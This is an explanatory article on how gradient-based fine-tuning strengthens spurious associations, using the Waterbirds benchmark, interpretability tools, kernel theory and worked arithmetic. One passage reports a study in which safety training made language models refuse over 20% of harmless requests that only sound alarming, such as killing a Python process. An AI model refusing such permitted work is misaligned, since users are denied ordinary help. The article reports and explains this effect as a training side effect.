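# How gradient-based fine-tuning changes internal representations and reinforces spurious associations

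## Fine-tuning, internal representations and spurious associations

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a neural network that has already been trained on a large, general dataset. A developer trains this pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Image classifiers and language-model assistants are commonly fine-tuned because it costs far less than training from scratch. Fine-tuning strengthens the model's reliance on whatever regularities in the smaller dataset help predict the answers. These include regularities that aren't part of the task but happen to accompany it in the developer's data, and a model that depends on them fails where they no longer hold.

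### The waterbird case

A widely used test case is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water, 95% of the landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists the resulting counts.

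| Group | Training photographs | Background points to |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | the right answer |
| Landbird on water | 184 | the wrong answer |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | the wrong answer |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | the right answer |

Photographs in which the background predicts the correct label are agreeing examples, and the other 240 are conflicting examples. A classifier that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of the training set.

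Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a widely used image network, until it classified every training photograph correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new photographs, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%. The average hides this problem because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set, which gives the conflicting photographs only a twentieth of the weight. With the same weighting, the classifier that uses only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

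Worst-group accuracy varies with the training recipe. Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8% from ordinary training, while Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, got 74.9%, with 93.6% overall. Their overall figure is not comparable with the 97.3%, because it counts all test photographs equally and half of those conflict. They also trained a version without the 240 conflicting photographs, a twentieth of the training data, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% and its overall accuracy to 68.4%. This model had still learned something about birds, since background alone would have given it 50% overall and 0% in the worst group.

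### Representations, features and the readout

A network processes a photograph in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the pattern of these activations is the layer's representation of the photograph. The readout, usually the last layer, is the set of weights that turns the final representation into a score for each answer. Izmailov and colleagues write the classifier as m = h ∘ e, where e turns the photograph into the final representation and h is the readout.

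A feature is a property of the input that a representation encodes, such as a hooked bill or a stretch of water behind the bird. Features often correspond to directions. If the list of activations is treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation, adding water to the scene moves the point in roughly the same direction whatever bird is in front. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested this on 300,000 composite images, each an object pasted onto a random background. It compared the representation of each composite with the sum of the representations of its object and background, using a similarity score on which 1 means an identical direction. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions, scored between 0.79 and 0.91. Networks trained only on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a large standard collection, scored between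 0.63 and 0.75. These scores probably overstate the fit somewhat, because the representations of natural images all lie in a narrow cone and so resemble one another anyway. The sum is still a useful first approximation, in which the background remains clearly present alongside the bird.

In the waterbird case, the bird's anatomy is the core feature because it determines the right answer both in the training data and outside it. The background is the spurious feature because it predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Relying on the background is a shortcut, which can arise because the representation hardly encodes the bird or because the readout gives the background too much weight. The second explanation is better supported for Waterbirds, since Izmailov and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% by training a new readout on a balanced set of photographs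 without changing the representation.

Pretrained models can also have spurious associations before any fine-tuning. Roder and Schweighofer tested models that had not been fine-tuned on Waterbirds. CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies by matching an image to a written description, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Zaazou and Thomas measured 51.3% for another version of CLIP. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, Qwen3-VL, which follows written instructions, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a shortcut from pretraining rather than create a new one, and testing only the fine-tuned model cannot distinguish these cases.

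### Loss, gradient and learning rate

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a classifier, the loss on one photograph is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient lists, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments. If it is too large, training becomes unstable, and if it is very small, the network stays near its pretrained state for a long time.

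The procedure then repeats on another batch of examples. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 photographs, a learning rate of 0.001 and 300 passes through the training set. An average batch holds about 122 agreeing photographs and six conflicting ones, of which one or two are waterbirds on land. An adjustment that makes "water behind the bird" count more towards "waterbird" lowers the loss on the 122 and raises it on the six. The batch's overall gradient pushes the model towards this adjustment until the model fits the agreeing photographs so well that they contribute little to the gradient.

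Results from early in training fit this arithmetic. After one pass through the data, Sagawa and colleagues' network had an average accuracy of 93.8% on new photographs and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Class imbalance may explain some of that gap. Landbirds make up 77% of the training set, so a network that can't yet tell the birds apart will be right more often if it predicts "landbird". If the worst group was waterbirds on land, as seems likely, this would also lower accuracy on that group.

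### Varieties of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they update. Full fine-tuning can update all of them, so the representation and the readout change together. A developer can instead freeze everything except the readout. The representation then stays unchanged from pretraining, and training changes only how much weight the readout gives each existing feature.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies in between. It freezes the pretrained matrix W and adds a trained update ΔW = BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096, the developer trains only 65,536. LoRA still changes representations in later layers, but in this example the update to each adapted matrix can act along at most eight directions.

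Methods also differ in the signal they use to measure success. The bird classifier learns from target answers, in this case the correct label for each photograph. Developers fine-tune language models in the same way on example answers, using a loss that falls as the model assigns those answers a higher probability.

A second signal is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or another model preferred. The loss may compare the probabilities the model gives the two answers. Alternatively, the developer may train a separate network on the pairs to predict these preferences, then use its scores as rewards. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, length predicts the preference, just as water predicts the waterbird.

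When a model is trained on rewards, it writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks the result, or another network. The model's answers are the training data, so the data changes as the model does. If an irrelevant habit happens to accompany high scores, the update makes it more common in the next answers, and so in the data for the next update.

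### Inspecting a network's internals

Accuracy figures show that a model fails on waterbirds in a forest, but not what happens inside it. Researchers have three main tools for studying this.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input. If it succeeds on new inputs, the property is readable from the representation. Izmailov and colleagues trained a probe on the final representation of a Waterbirds model to predict the background instead of the bird, and it had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. A bird probe trained on the skewed photographs could succeed by picking up the background, so they used a held-out set with equal numbers from every group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another safeguard, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned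 labels and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real labels.

A probe can read a property from a network's representation even if later layers never use it. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that also have a causal effect on behaviour. The looser sense, which includes any property a probe can read, suits the study of fine-tuning better, because a central question is when a property that the representation already encodes begins to affect the output.

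A researcher using a probe has to decide beforehand which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that need. It is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite each pattern of activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and to rebuild the original pattern from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the activation space, and a researcher interprets an entry by collecting the inputs on which it is active. One entry might respond to open water, another to long bills. Barez and colleagues caution that many features found this way may be illusory or play no causal role.

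Activation patching tests directly whether part of a network affects its output, by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose the network labels a gull on the sea correctly but calls the same gull in a forest a landbird. The researcher records a layer's activations on the sea photograph, then overwrites part of that layer with them while the network processes the forest photograph. If the answer changes to "waterbird", the output depends on information in the copied part. That information must concern the background, because the bird is the same in both photographs. The result applies only to the layer and component that were copied, and other parts of the network may carry the same information. Such redundancy also complicates the opposite experiment, in which researchers delete from the activations the information a probe was reading. A drop in performance shows that the information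 mattered, but unchanged performance shows little, since the network may hold a second copy.

### What makes an association spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not carry over to new data, was not one a person would have used, or was socially harmful. A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards and not by another. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang point out that a model that predicted the tide from the brightness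 might do reasonably well.

The sense of "spurious" that matters most for fine-tuning is that an association fails to carry over to new settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence that is present during development but absent in deployment. By this definition, nobody can tell from the training data alone whether a feature is spurious. If the bird classifier is attached to a camera at a lake where landbirds never cross the water, the background is good evidence. If the camera is then moved to a farmyard with ducks on the grass, the same weights give wrong answers. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with planted background correlations, treats the use of context as harmful only when the context is enough to trigger the answer even if the object isn't in the picture.

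Izmailov and colleagues discuss a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, the treatment for it. Networks trained on this dataset use the drain as a shortcut for identifying the condition. As far as the researchers know, the dataset has no healthy patients with drains, so the shortcut need not cause false alarms there. However, the networks are much worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients without a drain. Izmailov and colleagues want the model to do well on these patients, but they do not want it to ignore the drain when there is one.

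Gradient descent uses only the training data, in which the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit a given training set perfectly and that developers have limited control over which one training will find. The network of Sagawa and colleagues matched every training label, so its training accuracy could not distinguish it from the classifier they wanted. The difference was exposed by a test set with far more photographs in which the background conflicted with the label, built by people who already suspected that the network might rely on the background.

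Several kinds of evidence bear on how fine-tuning strengthens spurious associations. Mathematical theory can establish how a gradient step must change a representation in networks that meet the theory's assumptions. Experiments with planted correlations, such as those using the Waterbirds dataset, can show what a model comes to rely on when the experimenter controls both the relevant feature and the spurious one. Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning shows where it changed, though not always whether the change affects behaviour. Experiments with narrow datasets test how far a change spreads beyond the topic of training, and observations of models trained on naturally collected data show whether similar effects occur without planted correlations. Interventions that block or remove a particular association can test whether it causes the model's errors.

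## Theory: what a gradient update does to a representation

For the last layer of a classifier, a short calculation gives the exact effect of one update. Let h be a photograph's final representation and W the readout matrix, with one row per answer and one column per activation. The product z = Wh gives a score for each answer. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities p by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the right answer is y, the loss is −log p_y.

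The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is p − e_y, where e_y is a list with a 1 for the right answer and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule, the gradient is (p − e_y)hᵀ for W and Wᵀ(p − e_y) for h. The first is an outer product, a table of every entry of p − e_y multiplied by every entry of h. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so a step with learning rate η adds η(e_y − p)hᵀ to the readout W, where e_y − p is the residual, the gap between the target and the predicted probabilities.

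Suppose the model gives a photograph of a waterbird a probability of 0.6 for "waterbird". The residual is +0.4 for "waterbird" and −0.4 for "landbird". If the activation for water in the background is 2 and the activation for a hooked bill is 0.5, the step adds 0.8η to the weight from water to "waterbird" and 0.2η to the weight from the bill. It subtracts the same amounts from the corresponding "landbird" weights. The size of each change depends only on η, the residual and the activation, not on whether the feature is part of the bird or the background.

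Training passes the gradient for h back to the layer below as its error. If that layer computes h = Bu from its input u, the step adds ηWᵀ(e_y − p)uᵀ to B, which is again an outer product of the error passed back and the layer's input. If the layer has a nonlinearity, the error is first multiplied by the nonlinearity's slope. The same rule applies to each earlier layer.

The step also shifts the representation of a second photograph, with lower-layer activations u′, by η(u·u′)Wᵀ(e_y − p). The size of the shift depends on how much the two photographs' lower-layer activations overlap. With two answers, the shift's direction is the readout row for the right answer minus the row for the wrong one. If the readout already gives water a heavy weight, a step on a waterbird moves the representations of similar photographs towards the water direction, so a shortcut that begins in the readout can spread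 to the representation.

### What accumulates and what cancels

If a feature's activation is zero, its column of the update is also zero, so a step changes the readout only for features that the example activates. Optimisers add small exceptions, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever the example contains.

The larger an example's residual, the more strongly it pulls on the representation. An example that the model answers correctly with probability 0.99 has a residual of 0.01, so it pulls one-fiftieth as strongly as an example answered correctly with probability 0.5. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) followed single examples through the training of a small network on artificial data with three classes. When an example's label disagreed with those of its neighbours, the network's prediction for it first moved towards the neighbours'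 label. Once the network had fitted the neighbours, their pull faded and the prediction turned back towards the example's own label. A waterbird on land is in a similar position among landbirds on land, which may be why the network of Sagawa and colleagues did so badly on its worst group after one pass but eventually fitted every training photograph. Fading residuals also slow the learning of any feature that is still weak, an effect called gradient starvation.

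A batch's update is the sum of the updates from its examples. If a batch contains 100 photographs of waterbirds, each with a residual of 0.5 for "waterbird", and water has an activation of 1 in all of them, their contributions to the weight on water add up to 50. The direction the bird faces might have an activation of +1 or −1 at random, so its contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 5. With 1,000 photographs, the sums would be 500 and about 16.

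Updates from features that occur equally in both classes also cancel, because the residual for "waterbird" is positive on waterbirds and negative on landbirds. Fine-tuning data for a language model often lacks such opposing examples. If every target answer has the same tone, the updates reinforce that tone along with whatever the developer meant to teach.

In supervised fine-tuning, updates strengthen features that covary with the residual across the examples. The match with covariance is exact once the residuals average zero, which happens when the model has fitted a constant offset for each answer. A feature with zero weight gains weight if it was active and the residual was large, even though it played no part in the prediction, while a feature that produced a confident, correct answer gains almost none. It is therefore inaccurate to describe supervised fine-tuning as rewarding whatever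 produced correct predictions, as people sometimes describe training.

### The first step of a worked example

A model with two weights shows how a gradient update can favour the wrong feature. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature always equals 0.5y, so it determines the label but has a small scale. The spurious feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of cases. The model's score is the weighted sum of the two features, and both weights start at zero. The loss is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the score.

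When both weights are zero, the model gives each answer a probability of one half, so each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 0.5. The label times the core feature averages 0.5, and the label times the spurious feature averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. One step with learning rate η therefore adds 0.5 × 0.5η = 0.25η to the core weight and 0.5 × 0.9η = 0.45η to the spurious weight.

An agreeing example now has a margin of 0.125η + 0.45η = 0.575η. A conflicting example has a margin of 0.125η − 0.45η = −0.325η, so the model misclassifies it at any learning rate. The model has moved towards the less reliable feature because that feature is larger. A feature's scale affects the margin twice, first through the size of the weight update and then when the new weight multiplies the feature. If the core feature were c times the label, the conflicting margin would be η(c² − 0.9)/2, so c would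 have to exceed about 0.95 for the first step to classify conflicting examples correctly.

### Why strong features grow fastest

In a deep network, a feature reaches the output through several layers, which compounds the advantage of scale. Suppose a feature x passes through an encoder with gain b and then a readout weight a, so it contributes abx to the score. Let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the product ab. By the chain rule, one gradient step with a small learning rate η adds ηgb to a and ηga to b. To first order in η, the product ab grows by ηg(a² + b²).

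The product ab grows by 2ηg when a = b = 1 but by only 0.02ηg when a = b = 0.1, 100 times slower, even though the data supports both features equally. As long as g stays constant and a equals b, each product grows exponentially, so a feature with a head start keeps it until the residuals shrink.

Freezing the encoder removes the acceleration, but strongly encoded features keep their initial advantage. The product then grows at b² times the common gradient, where b is the feature's gain, so a feature with a gain of 1 still grows 100 times as fast as one with a gain of 0.1. Pretraining sets these gains, so a background it encoded strongly can outgrow a faintly encoded bill even when the fine-tuning data somewhat favours the bill.

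Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so its first step is roughly the same size, η, for every weight. In the encoder example, the product then grows by about η(a + b), and the strong feature's advantage falls from 100 to 10. In the two-weight example, both weights rise by η, and a conflicting example still has a negative margin, 0.5η − η = −0.5η. Adam equalises step sizes across individual weights, so its effect on features is harder to predict in a real network, where each feature is spread over many weights.

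### How one example changes the answer to another

The same algebra describes how training on one example affects the rest. If only the readout changes, a gradient step on photograph u changes the scores of photograph o by η(h_o·h_u)(e_y − p), which is the residual on u multiplied by the learning rate and the overlap of the two representations. The representations of two forest photographs overlap even if the birds differ, so training on a landbird in a forest raises the "landbird" score of a waterbird in a forest.

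Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied a general form of this relation to language models. In the notation of Ren's thesis, one step on example u changes the log-probabilities of the answers to example o by approximately

Δ log p(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u).

G is p − e_y, the residual with its sign reversed. K multiplies the gradients of the two examples' scores with respect to all the network's weights, so it is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way. When only the readout trains, K reduces to the overlap h_o·h_u. A subtracts the average change, weighted by the model's current probabilities, because probabilities must sum to one. The approximation omits terms of order η², which have little effect over one small step but can accumulate over many.

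Ren illustrated the formula with handwritten digits. After one gradient step on a "4", the network gave a higher probability of "4" to an image of a "9", which looks similar, and hardly changed its prediction for a "0". The ranking of such similarities stayed fairly stable through most of training, so the effects of individual steps added up. The resulting confusion between similar digits faded as the network converged.

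Ren and Sutherland suggest that the formula may explain one kind of false statement by language models, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. They also apply the formula to preference pairs, where lowering the probability of the rejected answer reverses the sign of the update. This raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, so most of the freed probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, which may be neither answer in the pair. They call this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why long training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common loss for preference pairs, can make even the preferred answers less likely.

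*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures K more directly, in safety training. It fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of toxic requests, but the refusal rate for harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process, rose above 20%. K between toxic and toxic-looking prompts was high from the start and stayed high, so training a model to refuse one kind also made it more likely to refuse the other. Separating the two kinds of prompt in the model's representations before safety training reduced the unnecessary refusals, which supports the view that the high K caused them. The measurement is limited because it used 25 prompts of each kind, an approximation of K, and only the first token (a word or word fragment) of each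 answer.

In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) measured such effects without computing K. They fine-tuned a model on one example at a time and recorded the change in loss on every other example. In a small image network, the influence was nearly symmetric, meaning that training on example i changed the loss on j about as much as training on j changed the loss on i. In Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, the influence was generally asymmetric and depended strongly on shared words and weakly on meaning. After training on the statements that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, the model was no more likely to write that A is bigger than C than that C is bigger than A.

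Matelsky and colleagues connect the symmetry with the theory of fixed features, but any network shows it under a small enough step of plain gradient descent. The asymmetry in Phi-3 therefore suggests that the steps were too large for the first-order formula to hold, or that the optimiser, like Adam, rescaled each weight's update separately. The dependence on words is more informative about spurious associations, because it suggests that K in language models can follow surface overlap more closely than the content a developer cares about.

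### When the training signal is a reward

Training on rewards uses the model's own output as the target. For an answer with reward r, the policy gradient method adds ηr(e_y − p)hᵀ to the readout at each token, where y is now the token the model wrote. This is the supervised update multiplied by the reward. A single rewarded answer strengthens everything that made it likely, including habits that had nothing to do with the reward, so the loose claim that training rewards whatever produced success is closest to true for this kind of training.

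Averaging over many answers removes part of the problem. Suppose a model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers, and half of the answers with bullets and half of those without receive a reward of 1. Rewarded answers with bullets make up 45% of the total and have a residual of 0.1, so together they push the model towards bullets by 0.045. Rewarded answers without bullets make up 5% and have a residual of 0.9, so they push it away by the same amount. The pushes cancel in expectation, but random drift remains when the model samples few answers. They also stop cancelling when bullets are correlated with reward. If 60% of bulleted answers and 50% of plain ones were rewarded, the net push towards bullets would be 0.009, whatever the reason for the difference.

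Reward updates also spread between contexts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits K into the overlap of the final representations and a second part that reflects changes in earlier layers. The overlap was large. Representations of different inputs had an average similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. If no two representations point in opposing directions, the overlap part of a positively rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, in every context.

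Tomihari uses this to explain why models give less varied answers after reward training, but the proof covers only one sampled answer at a time. If every answer gets the same reward, the updates cancel out when averaged over all the answers the model could give. So the loss of variety must come from differences in reward, or from chance when the model samples few answers.

### Fixed features or learned features

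The kernel K depends on the weights, so it can change during training. In the kernel regime, it hardly changes. The weights move so little that a linear approximation around the pretrained model describes the fine-tuned one: output ≈ pretrained output + (gradient at the pretrained weights)·(change in weights). Fine-tuning in this regime can reweight the features from pretraining but cannot build new ones.

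*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extended this theory from infinitely wide networks with random starting weights to pretrained language models and to the Adam optimizer. The aim was to explain why a model with more than 100 million weights does not overfit when it trains on a couple of dozen examples. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often followed the kernel predictions when a prompt recast the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the pretraining task.

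More recent work tries to impose the kernel regime deliberately. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues added a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between the current and the pretrained weights. They proved that the penalty keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their pretrained values, whereas the bound without it grows with training time. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on a sentiment task using LoRA, a penalty of λ = 10 reduced the distance moved from 2.52 to 0.34 and accuracy from 91.6% to 91.2%. At λ = 50, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

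The theory fit the experiments less closely than one would expect from those figures. On the same task, the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation was 2.79 with no penalty, 3.40 with a weak one (λ = 0.1) and 2.30 at λ = 10, so the weak penalty made the approximation worse. The proofs also assume squared loss and plain gradient descent, which the experiments did not use.

Other evidence favours learned features. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed that training makes each layer amplify its inputs in proportion to their influence on the output. Formally, the layer's weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose, WᵀW, becomes proportional to the average outer product of the output's gradient with itself. They proved this for restricted training schemes, and in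 ordinary training on 121 datasets the two matrices had a median correlation above 0.85. They also trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with a fixed first layer. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the network with a trainable first layer made far fewer errors on new photographs.

Gradient descent amplifies spurious features in the same way. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. Replacing every person's lips with those of one individual lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while replacing the region around the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to just above chance. They also trained a network on pictures of planes and trucks with a small star in the corner, whose colour matched the label. The network fitted nearly all the training pictures before its first layer had changed much, then amplified the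 star. These networks started from random weights, so the results show that gradient descent can amplify spurious features, but not how much it does so in a typical fine-tuning run.

The encoder example connects the two accounts because its kernel, (a² + b²)xx′, is the earlier growth factor multiplied by the two inputs. If a and b start at 1, raising each by 0.1 increases the factor by 21%, so treating it as constant is tolerable. If they start at 0.1, the same rise quadruples it. The kernel account should therefore work best for gentle fine-tuning that draws on strong pretrained features, and worst where the model has to build up a weak one, which is a problem when the weak feature is the core feature.

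### How full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied a network with two linear layers, a pretrained feature extractor and a new readout that starts at random or at zero. The gradient update to the extractor is an outer product with the training inputs, so it doesn't change the features of inputs orthogonal to all of them. Because the readout adapts to the changed features at the same time, it fits the unchanged ones badly.

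For example, suppose a model with two inputs has the pretrained feature x₁ + x₂, and the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). A readout weight of 2 would then be correct for all inputs. In the training data, x₂ is always zero. Starting from a readout weight of zero, full fine-tuning with very small steps raises the readout weight to 1.25 and the feature extractor's weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.60. Their product is 2, so the training error is zero. But the extractor's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. Training only the readout would have raised its weight to 2, which is correct for both inputs.

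Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. If the pretrained features are perfect and the test data includes directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning from a random readout has some error on the test data throughout training, while training only the readout has none. They then compared three procedures on ten image benchmarks whose test data differs from the training data.

| Procedure | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy on shifted data |
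|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Readout first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Early stopping did not close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and readout-only training 67.1%. Three benchmarks with large shifts account for most of the gap. In one, models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings, and full fine-tuning scored 55.5% against 79.7% for readout-only training. Full fine-tuning did better on the two benchmarks whose test sets closely resemble the training data.

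The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy gap. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign but is small, whereas under the linear theory, directions absent from training should not move at all. In a deep network, familiar and unfamiliar images share many lower-layer activations, so an update for one also moves the other. Training the readout first had a much larger effect, cutting both distances by a factor of almost 20. This is consistent with the gradient for h, Wᵀ(p − e_y), because a fitted readout leaves a smaller residual and passes it back along directions that suit the task.

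Ren later analysed feature drift in the two-stage procedure in terms of the energy and direction of adaptation, so the length of the first stage can be used to control how far the features move. Tomihari applied the procedure to reward training, where the readout changed faster than any other part of the network, and found that optimisation was faster when the readout was trained alone first. The mechanism there seems to differ from the one in supervised fine-tuning.

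Training the readout first protects pretrained features, but it does not stop the readout from learning a shortcut. In the two-weight example, the features are fixed, yet the first step still favours the spurious one. Izmailov and colleagues' new readout improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because they trained it on balanced photographs.

### What the new data cannot reach

Fine-tuning that preserves pretrained features can also preserve a model's reliance on spurious ones. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) restates a result from Xue and colleagues (2023) using a model with one weight per feature. If the pretrained weight on a spurious feature is not zero, and that feature is always zero in the fine-tuning data, every update to the weight is zero. The model therefore relies on the feature as much as it did before fine-tuning, and the training loss does not reflect this.

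The inherited association can then combine with a new one. Roh and colleagues give the example of a duck classifier whose pretrained model relies on the background, while most of the ducks in the fine-tuning data are white. The fine-tuned model may rely on both background and colour, whereas a model trained from scratch on the same pictures would learn only the reliance on colour. They found results consistent with this when they fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products. Across 20 kinds of shift in the test data, the fine-tuned model did worse than both the pretrained model and a model trained from scratch, though this comparison does not identify which features were responsible.

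The result holds exactly only when the feature is absent from the fine-tuning data. If backgrounds appear but vary independently of the label, a model that relies on them makes errors that depend on the background. The residual then covaries with the background in the direction opposite to the model's weight on it, so the updates shrink that weight. Removing every background from the pictures would therefore leave an inherited reliance on backgrounds in place, while adding pictures with misleading backgrounds would reduce it.

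## Theory: why a spurious feature can outgrow the intended one

In the two-weight model, the core feature is always 0.5 times the label, and the spurious feature equals the label in 95% of examples. With a learning rate of η = 4, the first step raises the core weight from zero to 1.0 and the spurious weight from zero to 1.8. The margin is then 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 on examples where it conflicts, so the model misclassifies the conflicting examples.

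For the logistic loss, the residual on an example with margin m is 1/(1 + e^m), which is now about 0.09 on agreeing examples and 0.79 on conflicting ones. Each conflicting example pulls almost nine times as hard as an agreeing one, but agreeing examples are 19 times as common. Their total pull is therefore larger, at 0.95 × 0.09 ≈ 0.087 against 0.05 × 0.79 ≈ 0.039 from the conflicting examples.

Both groups pull the core weight upwards, so its gradient is half the sum of the two pulls, 0.063. That is a quarter of its value at the first step, although the core feature still predicts the label perfectly. The pulls on the spurious weight oppose each other, leaving a gradient of 0.047. The second step raises the core weight to 1.25 and the spurious weight to 1.99, and the margin on conflicting examples falls further, to −1.36.

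Continuing the same arithmetic gives the following course.

| Steps taken | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin, agreeing | Margin, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.99 | 2.61 | −1.36 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 3.17 | −1.19 |
| 22 | 3.87 | 1.89 | 3.83 | +0.05 |

The spurious weight peaks after six steps, when the total gradients on it from the few conflicting examples and the many agreeing ones cancel. The model first classifies the conflicting examples correctly after 22 steps. Stopping at step six would give a model with 95% accuracy overall but zero accuracy on the worst group, even though the loss had fallen at every step.

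### The long run

If training continues without limit, the core weight keeps growing, ever more slowly, while the spurious weight converges to half the logarithm of the ratio of agreeing to conflicting examples, here ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.47. At that value, the opposing gradients from the two groups of examples cancel. The spurious weight never returns to zero, but it becomes negligible relative to the core weight, so the model relies increasingly on the core feature alone.

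This happens whenever any examples conflict, but it takes longer when a smaller share of them do. If one example in 10,000 conflicts, the spurious weight settles near 4.6, and the core weight has to pass 9.2 before the model gets the conflicting examples right.

With no conflicting examples, every step moves the core and spurious weights in the ratio 0.5 to 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example at least a given margin. For a margin of 1, the weights are 0.4 on the core feature and 0.8 on the spurious one. The model would give a conflicting example a margin of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it would misclassify all such examples however long it trained.

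The favourable long-run result depends on the model having only two features. A real network can also fit a conflicting photograph by memorising it. Suppose the core feature has an activation of 1/2 and the spurious feature 1, and the training set's only conflicting example has a unique watermark with an activation of 2. The maximum-margin solution then gives all three features a weight of 2/3. Every training example has a margin of 1, but a new conflicting example without the watermark has a margin of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and is misclassified. The network of Sagawa and colleagues may have memorised its training photographs of waterbirds on land in this way.

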